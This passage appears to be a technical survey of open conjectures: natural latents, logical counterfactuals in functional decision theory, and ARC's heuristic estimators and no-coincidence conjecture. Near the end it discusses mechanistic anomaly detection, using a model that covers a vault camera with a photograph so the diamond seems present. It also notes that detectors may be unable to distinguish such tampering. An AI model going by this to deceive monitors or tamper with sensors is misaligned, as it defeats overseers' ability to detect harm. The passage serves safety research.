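The natural latent is whether the numbers are low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Either number alone determines it, and X and Y are independent within each range.

Now move one millionth of the probability to the cell where X = 2 and Y = 3. This joins the blocks, so f and g must equal the same constant everywhere. A constant carries no information, and X and Y are not independent, so an exact natural latent no longer exists. But whether X is low or high is still an approximate natural latent, with a total error of about 0.00002 bits.

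Some data don't have a good approximate latent either. Let X be a fair coin flip and let Y be a copy of it that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. X and Y share 0.531 bits of information. A constant latent explains none of this, so its error is 0.531 bits. A latent that copies X explains all of it, but someone who sees only Y has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X. No function of X and Y has a total error below 0.469 bits.

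### Two batches of 1,000 flips

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. At first she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch shows whether heads or tails came up more often, and Carol can usually guess it from the second batch unless the bias is close to one half. Her average uncertainty about the median, given the second batch, is 0.058 bits. The general bound counts this error twice, so it guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, the inequality above lowers that bound to 0.058 bits.

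Neither the median nor the bias is a good natural latent by the definition above. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. Given the median, they still share about 2.9 bits, so the median fails mediation. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, but 1,000 flips are too few to determine its later decimal places.

A weaker form of redundancy allows for this. It requires only that once we have seen one batch, the other tells us little more about L:

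I(L; Y | X) and I(L; X | Y) are both small.

For the bias, each of these is about half a bit, because doubling the number of flips makes the estimate √2 times more precise.

Wentworth and Lorell introduced latents of this weaker kind in *Natural Latents: The Math* and call them stochastic natural latents. They later introduced the stricter kind in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* and proved that such a latent is approximately unique. A stochastic latent need not be, since it still passes all the tests after we add random noise to it.

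### The conjecture and its first proof

Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one. On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a kind of converse: if some data have an approximate stochastic natural latent, they also have an approximate deterministic one whose error is only a few times larger. This is easy to prove when the errors are zero, because the data then fall into blocks, and the block's label is a deterministic latent.

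A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave an everyday example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, neither tells you anything about the other. Once you have looked at the mirror, your skin tells you little more about the temperature, but you still don't know it exactly. The deterministic latent would be whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs up. (This works only if goose pimples start and stop at about the same temperature as the fog.)

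The conjecture mattered because each definition had a drawback. According to the announcement of *Natural Latents*, an earlier version of the paper needed "an ugly and confusing caveat" because of stochastic latents, while deterministic latents gave cleaner theorems but seemed to fit fewer real cases. If the conjecture was true, Wentworth and Lorell could use the cleaner definition without losing generality.

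On 22 August 2025 they published a proof in which the error could grow by a factor of at most 9. The proof had two main steps.

1. **Resample.** Replace L with a new latent, drawn at random from the probabilities that Y alone gives to the values of L. The new latent depends on X only through Y, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The other errors should grow by a limited factor.
2. **Improve and merge.** Among the latents that do at least as well, choose one whose errors cannot all be reduced further. Then merge those of its values that can occur with the same value of Y. In the proof this does no harm and leaves a latent that Y determines exactly.

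Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty and wrote that they would largely abandon stochastic latents.

### How the proof failed

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty themselves. Instead they studied the published proof, hoping to improve its bound. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*).

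The flaw was in the first step, which relied on a separate result in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). That paper's argument first shrinks all the errors by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time. It then uses the fact that for two nearly equal distributions P and Q, the KL divergence (in natural logarithms) is close to twice the sum of (√P − √Q)². This sum behaves like the square of an ordinary distance, so small steps add up to a small total.

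But the approximation requires P/Q to be close to 1, and shrinking both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. Suppose an event has probability 0.4z under P and 0.0004z under Q. As z tends to zero, the difference between the two probabilities vanishes, but P/Q stays at 1,000, and the KL divergence stays at more than three times its supposed approximation.

The result itself is also false, as a small example shows. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1. Both are 0 nine times in ten, X is 0 and Y is 1 once in a billion times, and both are 1 otherwise. Let L be a fair coin flip when X is 1, and 0 when X is 0. Someone who knows X learns nothing more about L from Y, while someone who knows Y learns more from X only because of the rare case, which contributes an error of about one billionth of a bit.

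We now resample L from Y. In the rare case, the new latent has a 50% chance of being 1, although someone who sees only that X is 0 would consider this almost impossible. The KL divergence penalises such surprises heavily, so the error rises to about 15 billionths of a bit. This is 15 times the original error, but the theorem allowed at most 9 times. The ratio grows without limit as the rare case becomes rarer.

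Harwood and Gillen's counterexample had a ratio above 10, and with Lorell's help they found others in which it was unbounded. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical searches but had attributed them to rounding errors. Harwood and Gillen at first suspected the same, and one of them spent a day looking for a bug. They then repeated the calculation in exact arithmetic, and the counterexample was still there. Soon afterwards Wentworth and Lorell estimated a probability of more than 80 per cent that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw" for much of their theory.

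The translation theorem, published in September before anyone found the flaw, still holds because its proof deals directly with deterministic latents and doesn't use the failed result. But Wentworth and Lorell lost their reason for thinking that the deterministic case covered the others. They added a correction to the announcement, which now states that the problem "is still open".

### Attempts to repair it

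On 31 October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling step with a different measure of error, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. An event's probability under either distribution is at most twice its probability under the average, so a very rare event can't dominate the total. Resampling then gives a latent whose errors are each at most five times the sum of the original three. But Lorell was unsure whether this was the right measure, and the original conjecture remained unproved.

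Harwood and Gillen tried another approach, using three simple deterministic latents that are always available: a constant, with error I(X; Y); a copy of X, with error H(X | Y); and a copy of Y, with error H(Y | X). The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of these errors.

A reader showed that this can't work in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but each of the three simple latents has an error of k bits.

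Numerical searches were more encouraging. When X and Y had two possible values each, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three values each, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79. Harwood and Gillen considered these results moderately strong evidence for the conjecture and suggested in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

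### The Lean proof

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell posted a proof in Lean, found in about a month of work with AI models. For any X and Y with finitely many values, there is a function D of X and Y such that, for every latent L,

I(X; Y | D) + H(D | X) + H(D | Y) ≤ C × [I(X; Y | L) + I(L; X | Y) + I(L; Y | X)].

The constant C is the same for all data, however many values X and Y can take. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771.

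Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. Here the evidence that it was is unusually good, because another researcher had written a formal version of the conjecture without AI before Lorell's post appeared, and Lorell's files proved that version too with a little connecting code. The result also passed a stricter checker designed to resist attempts to fool Lean.

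The proof gives little insight into why the theorem is true. Lorell did not write it out in prose and had not studied its details closely. The proof is also non-constructive, so it does not show how to find D. A computer could in principle find D by trying every way of grouping the pairs of values, but if X and Y have ten values each, there are more than 10^115 groupings.

Other people soon improved the result, also with AI help, lowering C to 698 and then to 96. Another proof covers any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number. Further work showed that C must be at least 1.948. Earlier numerical searches had suggested ratios of about 1.82 and 1.84, so they had missed the worst cases.

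### How much the constant matters

Suppose a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 1.771 bits. With C = 96 the bound is 0.096 bits, and with C = 2 it would be 0.002 bits.

Such a guarantee is useful only if it is smaller than the error a trivial latent already achieves. If X and Y are both yes-or-no observations, then I(X; Y) + H(Y | X) = H(Y), which is at most 1 bit, so either a constant or a copy of Y has an error of at most half a bit. A guarantee of 1.771 bits is therefore useless for such data, while one of 0.096 bits improves on the half-bit bound.

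Even a factor of 96 is far too large to be useful for Carol's coin. The bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits, but a constant latent already achieves 3.9 bits. If the factor were near 2, the guaranteed error would be at most about 2 bits, which would show that some deterministic latent does better than a constant one.

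The theorem can also rule out latents. For the coin flip and its unreliable copy, no deterministic latent has a total error below 0.469 bits, so no stochastic latent has a total error below 1/96 of that, or about 0.0049 bits.

### A stricter version that is false

The theorem limits only the sum of the errors, so the deterministic latent D may be worse at mediation but better at redundancy than L. One reader wanted a stronger result, in which D mediates at least as well as L and D's redundancy error is at most a constant times L's.

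Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample that uses the same coin flip X and unreliable copy Y. Let L equal X one time in 1,000, at random, and be blank otherwise. L's redundancy error is 0.001 × 0.469, or about 0.0005 bits. L also mediates very slightly better than a constant, so a constant D narrowly fails the new requirement. Any other function of X and Y has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, which is 1,000 times that of L. If L reveals X more rarely, the ratio is larger, so no fixed factor works.

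A stochastic latent can use a coin flip to mix two strategies in any proportion, while a deterministic one is limited to one or the other. The example doesn't contradict Lorell's theorem, because L and a constant have almost the same total error, about 0.531 bits. The example also stops being a counterexample if D is allowed to mediate even slightly worse than L, provided L reveals X rarely enough.

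### The largest shared variable

In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered another bounty, for a stronger conjecture whose proof would also have settled the April one. They call a variable a redund if it satisfies redundancy, here in the weaker, stochastic sense. They asked whether every pair X and Y has a maximal redund, one that contains nearly all the information about X and Y found in any other redund, again with errors only a few times larger.

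Grisha Pochuev has since given a counterexample. Let X be a string of n random bits, and let Y be a copy of X that is completely erased with a small probability ε. Each bit of X is a redund with error ε, because once Y is known, X adds information about that bit only if Y was erased. A maximal redund must therefore contain nearly all n bits.

One obvious candidate, X itself, has an error of nε bits, because Y carries no information about any of the n bits when it is erased. This exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once n is large enough. The other, Y, has an error of roughly ε log₂(1/ε) bits, because Y shows whether the erasure happened, which cannot be determined from X. This exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough. Pochuev's argument shows that no compromise between the two avoids both problems.

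This refutes the conjecture in the form Wentworth and Lorell wanted, in which one constant works for all data. Pochuev has asked them to assess the counterexample for the bounty, which allowed for partial payment. The April conjecture was the weaker of the two, and Lorell's proof shows that it is true even though it can't be proved by way of the stronger one.

### Natural latents in real data and in AI systems

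Lorell's theorem settles whether one kind of natural latent implies the other, but it doesn't show that real data have either. Wentworth and Lorell give several cases where they expect a natural latent, including the temperature of a gas and the quantities that a random process preserves over long periods, but they argue informally and do not measure the errors. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* they suggested looking in datasets for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any such triple would show that a stochastic natural latent exists, and Lorell's theorem would then give a deterministic one, although perhaps with too large an error to be useful.

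Even if real data have natural latents, people and AI systems might not use them. Wentworth and Lorell argue that they often will, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what X and Y have in common, and a system with limited capacity has reason to keep its summaries small. As evidence that concepts converge, they point out that children learn words from a few examples, that researchers find interpretable features in neural networks, and that separately trained networks seem to develop similar internal representations. None of this directly tests mediation or redundancy, and the paper includes no measurements on trained networks. Two networks might also have similar representations simply because they were trained on similar data.

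To test this directly, researchers would choose a variable that a network represents and two sets of observations, then measure the three errors. To apply the translation theorem, they would also have to check that the network and the people make the same predictions about those observations, though the network and the people could disagree about everything else. This condition is demanding for an AI system that predicts the world much better than people do. A system that doesn't meet it may still share many human concepts, but the theorem can't guarantee that.

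## Decision theories that assume logical counterfactuals

Functional decision theory relies on an assumption that, unlike the conjecture about natural latents, nobody has yet stated precisely enough for Lean to check a proof of it. An agent that follows this theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. But a deterministic procedure gives only one output for each input, so supposing any other output is supposing something mathematically impossible, such as that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. The theory therefore assumes that some operation can take an impossible supposition and return sensible probabilities for everything else. Researchers call the resulting judgements logical counterfactuals, but they have not agreed on a definition of the operation or proved that one is impossible.

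### One box or two

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains the theory with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

Causal decision theorists judge an action only by what it causes, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the chance that box B is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So a causal agent takes both, but the predictor usually predicts this and leaves box B empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

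An agent following functional decision theory treats its choice and the prediction as outputs of the same procedure, like the answers of two calculators working on the same sum. If the procedure's output were different, the prediction would be too. Taking only box B then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes only box B.

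Evidential decision theorists, who choose the action that would be the best news, usually take one box as well. They disagree with functional decision theorists about a hypothetical case in which a lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent abstains because smoking would be bad news, though some evidential theorists dispute this. A functional agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute or predict anyone's decision. The missing operation therefore has to change predictions along with the agent's output but leave lesions unchanged.

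### The missing operation

Yudkowsky and Soares first write the theory with an operator called true, which updates the agent's beliefs P to a scenario in which a given sentence holds. After observing x, the agent picks the action a that maximises

E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)),

where V is the value of the outcome and FDT(P, x) is the output of the agent's own procedure. They concede that "it's not clear how to define" this operator. As a substitute, they assume that someone gives the agent a graph whose arrows show how each mathematical fact affects everything else. The agent changes the node for its procedure's output and follows the arrows.

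In Newcomb's problem, the theorist draws an arrow from the agent's procedure to the prediction, and the expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000 follow. The calculation is sound, but it depends almost entirely on the arrow, and nobody has a general method for drawing such arrows. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, list some of the difficulties. The method would have to recognise a copy of the agent's procedure written in another programming language, and handle an opponent who copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, rely on the same notion of dependence, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that the theory still needs "something like a formal theory of logical causality".

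### How to prove that $5 is better than $10

Ordinary logic might seem to supply the operation: suppose that the procedure outputs a, and see what follows. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the five-and-ten problem to show why this can fail. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Its program, A, knows its own code and the code of U, which pays out whatever A chooses. For a long but limited time, A searches for proofs of statements of the form

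"if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y".

If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let S be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof within reach of the search. Then A finds a proof that favours the $5 and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because A takes the $5 and receives $5.
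3. The second half is also true. A does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true, and A's proof system can verify this argument.
5. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. So S is provable.

Given enough time, A therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Because the search is limited, the full argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. S is true, but its second half is vacuous, so it doesn't show what the $10 bill is worth.

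The agent chooses the $5 here only because its program takes the $5 if it finds a proof and otherwise defaults to the $10. An agent that acts on the shortest proof it can find would do better, since it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if someone rewrites U in a complicated way, the misleading proof can become the shortest, because it doesn't depend on U's details.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its action doesn't reliably help either. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential agent that can take either $1 or $100, and takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray disturbs its circuits, after which it needs a $1,000 check-up. For this agent, taking the $100 is correlated with a net loss of $900, so it keeps taking the $1.

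### Philosophers on impossible antecedents

Philosophers have long disagreed about "if" statements whose first part could not be true. On David Lewis's account, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the statement is vacuously true whatever C is. Both "if the procedure took two boxes, box B would be empty" and "if the procedure took two boxes, box B would be full" are then true, and the agent has no basis for choosing.

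Daniel Nolan and others think that some counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are false. For example, nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, but it seems false that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly done so, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. It seems true that they would not have. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago explain such judgements using impossible worlds, where a contradiction or a mathematical falsehood can hold without everything else holding too. On this account, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is false if its consequent does not hold in the closest worlds where the antecedent does.

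Timothy Williamson defends the standard view, on which every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true. We normally reject "if A, then C" once we accept "if A, then not C", and Williamson argues that this usually reliable rule of thumb misleads us when A is impossible. Proofs by contradiction also fit the standard view, since a mathematician who supposes there is a largest prime is willing to derive anything that follows, including a contradiction.

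Resolving this debate would not settle whether functional decision theory has the operation it needs. If Nolan, Berto and Jago are right, someone still has to define which impossible worlds are closest, which is the same missing definition in another form. Even if Williamson is right about English, a computer could still use a procedure that assigns different values to impossible options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which only have to lead to good decisions.

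### Searching for proofs from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof search that avoids the five-and-ten trap. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10. To take the $5 at this stage, it would need a proof that "if A() = 5 then U() = 10". Since U always equals A, this would prove that the agent does not take the $5. But on finding the proof, the agent would take the $5, so the proof system would have proved something false. If the proof system proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent takes the $10.

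This search needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want a definition, not a practical program. A bigger problem is that when outcomes depend on chance, an agent often can't prove which outcome an action will have. The agent can also do worse because it predicts too well. Suppose it and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number they wrote in dollars if the sum is at most 10, but nothing otherwise. A human who knows that the agent will predict the choice can safely write 9, because the agent will prove that the human writes 9 and will then write 1.

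The search also fails as a general account of what would have happened. A program that always chooses the worst of three options, Low, Medium and High, provably never chooses Medium. The statement "if it chose Medium, it would get the best outcome" is therefore provable, and the search may recommend Medium over High. An agent analysing its own choice avoids this error because of how it acts when it finds a proof. It never needs sensible values for the options it rejects, and the method doesn't provide them.

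### Conditioning a logical inductor

A logical inductor can handle uncertainty about unproved statements by using its market prices as their probabilities. An agent could use those prices to estimate its payoff conditional on each action, then choose the action with the highest estimate. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the five-and-ten problem comes back for such an agent.

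Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that taking the $10 would pay nothing, while taking the $5 would pay $5. The agent takes the $5. The bet about the $5 is correct, and the bet about the $10 is void because its condition never came true. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. Logical inductors guarantee that no efficient trader can exploit the market, but this guarantee does not correct the error, because the bet about the $10 is void every time.

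The usual fix is to make the agent occasionally try every action, at moments it can't predict. The false bet then loses money and the agent learns to take the $10. But the agent might try a disastrous action, and the fix also fails in a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent also receives $100 times the probability that the inductor assigns to its taking the $5. In each round this bonus is already set when the agent experiments, so taking the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent settles on the $10 and earns little more than $10 a round, although an agent that reliably took the $5 would earn nearly $105. The agent learns from its experiments what happens when it acts unpredictably, but the bonus depends on how it predictably acts.

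*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* proposes another definition based on logical inductors, but its author later added a note that it has major flaws.

### Is the theory undefined?

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that without an account of its counterfactuals the theory is only a "promissory note". For example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running the agent's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading an agent following functional decision theory should treat her forecast like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem and take both boxes. But nobody can be sure without a definition of the counterfactuals. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses a version of Newcomb's problem that people could actually set up, and argues that if ending up poorer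 counts against causal decision theory there, it counts equally against functional decision theory.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator computes something different from ours, but if it means "positive", the two differ only in notation.

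Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what else would change if a procedure had an output for one problem that it cannot have. If its outputs for other problems would change too, an agent might choose an action because of the benefits of a different action in an unrelated problem. Schwarz suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is possible. That seems to work when a predictor has studied this particular agent. It is less clear what the supposition implies about a twin who runs the same program in another room, since it doesn't mention her.

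Demski replied to MacAskill that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because functional decision theory was meant to cover several related theories. One of these, updateless decision theory, gives clear answers in games with a single player. The agent compares policies, which are rules for what to do after each observation, by their expected value before the game begins. When a predictor simulates the agent, the rules of the game specify how the prediction depends on the policy. The expected values of $990,000 and $11,000 then follow without supposing anything impossible, so theorists can drop the assumption for such games.

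MacAskill's best-known objection also depends on the theory making a clear recommendation. An agent sees a bomb in the left box and can pay $100 to take the right box instead. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that she put the bomb there because she expected the agent to go right. An agent who follows functional decision theory goes left and burns to death, which MacAskill considers absurd. Demski agrees that the theory recommends going left, but defends the choice because, before the game, a policy of going left saves $100 at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death.

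### What would count as a refutation

The assumption is false if the operation must return probabilities that obey all the usual rules, with probability 1 for every mathematical truth. The procedure's actual output is a mathematical truth, so any other output must have probability 0, yet the operation is supposed to give one of those other outputs probability 1. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by James Joyce in support of their theory, but Schwarz concludes that it does not carry over, because it requires coherent probabilities. Small graphs like the one for Newcomb's problem avoid the contradiction by leaving out the arithmetic that would reveal it. This refutation leaves weaker versions of the assumption open, as the one for program obfuscation did.

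Refuting those would require an agreed list of requirements and a proof that no operation meets them all. The simple cases suggest some possible requirements. The operation should change predictions but not lesions, assign the $10 bill a value of $10 even for an agent that takes the $5, and give the same result however the program is written.

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* adds a harder test called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. Suppose the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing has a good result. If it could also prove that crossing leads to −10 and crossed anyway, its proof system would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's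 theorem it is therefore provable, and the agent never crosses, even if its proof system is consistent.

Demski also argues that an agent's counterfactual estimates should match its ordinary conditional ones, since otherwise someone could sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But an agent that calculates its counterfactual estimates from its conditional ones falls into the troll's trap. Demski proposes that the two should agree in real situations without logic forcing them to agree in hypothetical ones, but had not constructed an operation with this property. A proof that no such operation exists would refute the assumption for anyone who accepts both the betting test and the troll test.

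Even then, the verdicts about single-player games would still hold, because they follow from comparing policies. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that a theorist who describes such a game from outside has already solved most of the problem by separating the agent from its surroundings. An agent that has to find its own copies and predictors in the world doesn't start with that description. Demski's reply also doesn't cover games with several players, where agents with different programs may be trying to predict one another.

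## Alignment guarantees that assume an estimator or a stable debate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has a gap in its plans for making AI safe, similar to the missing operation in functional decision theory. It needs an algorithm that makes sensible estimates from incomplete mathematical arguments, and it set out its hopes for one before anyone knew whether such an algorithm exists. Researchers who study AI debate are further along because they have protocols with proofs, but the proofs help only with questions whose answers have a certain kind of robust argument.

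### Estimating from an incomplete argument

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask for a heuristic estimator, which would take a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always return a best guess. The guess could change if someone supplied another argument. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts only a complete proof and otherwise gives no estimate.

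The arguments are ordinary deductions except for one kind of step, called the presumption of independence. In this step, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y when we know nothing about how X and Y are related.

We can estimate the number of twin prime pairs below a million by treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent. A number near t is prime with a chance of about 1/ln t, so both are prime with a chance of about 1/(ln t)², and adding up these chances gives about 6,250 pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 and other small primes partly offsets this. With these corrections the estimate rises to about 8,250, and the true count is 8,169. The independence assumption would also give about 6,250 pairs for x and x + 1, which is far too high because one of the two numbers is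 always even.

Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that meets six requirements.

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. For every proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
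5. Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
6. If no argument suggests that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

These rules are easy to break. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint between the best bounds anyone has proved. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) all lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each 1/2, for a total of 2. But the four products always add to 1, so the estimator violates the second requirement. A sensible estimator would give each product 1/4.

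In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six requirements. Two of the six were informal, because nobody had defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it suggests a relation. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds another condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Nobody requires every valid argument to improve the estimate, because if two overlooked effects cancel out, an argument that reveals only one of them makes the estimate worse.

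The informal version of this reasoning works well enough to make the project attractive. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they could not rule out their own bias.

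### What the estimator is for

One intended use of an estimator is to estimate the chance of rare failures. Suppose an AI system does something catastrophic only when nine conditions hold at once, each with a chance of 1 in 10. If the conditions are independent, the chance of failure is one in a billion, and testers would need about three billion random trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. An estimator given an argument that identifies the nine conditions could multiply their probabilities instead. But the safety of this method depends on how well correlations are searched for, because if the conditions tend to occur together, the true chance could be as high as 1 in 10, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 100 million.

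The other use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Mark Xu of ARC discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). The aim is to notice when something unusual is happening inside a neural network, in case the network is about to act against its users. Suppose a model predicts that a vault's camera will keep showing a diamond. In training, it predicts this because the diamond stays where it is. Later it is given a plan in which someone sticks a photograph over the lens, and it predicts the same picture. The output looks normal, but the explanation that worked in training no longer accounts for the prediction, so the detector should raise an alarm.

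This could fail even with a good estimator. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers pairs of different mechanisms that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. If "the diamond is there" and "someone covered the lens" were such a pair, the alarm would not go off. The post discusses four ways to deal with sensor tampering even in that case.

These uses are still hopes. ARC had no complete definition of an estimator from which to prove anything, whereas cryptographers who planned uses for iO in advance could prove them secure from its exact definition.

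### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plans also assume that there is an explanation for why a trained network does far better on its training data than a random one, and that an algorithm could use this explanation even if no person could understand it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed more generally that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

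In 2025 Eric Neyman tried to make part of this exact, in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the statement that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that

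- for every C for which P(C) is true, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V output 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π does.

A random circuit here could have n² layers of n gates each, with every gate chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

To see why P(C) would be a coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all the strings of 3n bits. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n free bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. Each gives an output ending in n zeros with a chance of 1/2^n. We therefore expect about

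2^(2n) × 1/2^n = 2^n

of them to do so. The chance that none does is about

(1 − 1/2^n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we expect 1,024 hits. The chance of no hits at all is about 1 in 10^445, so a circuit with none needs an explanation. Sometimes the explanation is easy. For example, if C flips every bit, an input that ends in n zeros always gives an output that ends in n ones. The conjecture is that every such circuit has an explanation short enough for V to check.

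V can't settle the matter by trying random inputs, because finding a hit in an ordinary circuit takes about 2^n attempts. An earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits that always output 1, failed because a few random trials would have been enough to reject most circuits that don't.

The 99 per cent matters because if V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Given a logical formula F, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves the last n bits alone when F is true and flips them all when F is false. For this circuit, P(C) holds exactly when no setting of the variables makes F true, so such a V could check short proofs that formulas have no solution. The conjecture lets V make mistakes on structured circuits. For example, suppose C leaves the first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only the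 scrambled bits then matter, and 2^n of their settings end in n zeros. We expect just one of these to give an output ending in n zeros. The chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept all the circuits of this kind for which none does, and will probably accept many others as well.

ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics probably cannot prove it, since a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by pure luck. Someone might still write down a particular V and have good reasons to think it works. ARC's Jacob Hilton added that some luck is normal. There are 1,024 statements that take ten bits to write down, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. Only an excess over this rate needs explaining. Hilton also said that if P(C) turned out not to be false for almost all random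 reversible circuits, its being true would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

A proof or refutation of the conjecture would not settle ARC's larger question. V might work without using anything we would call an explanation, and the conjecture might fail because of a detail of its wording. ARC wrote that it might still respond to a refutation by losing faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and looking for another research direction.

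### ARC's change of direction

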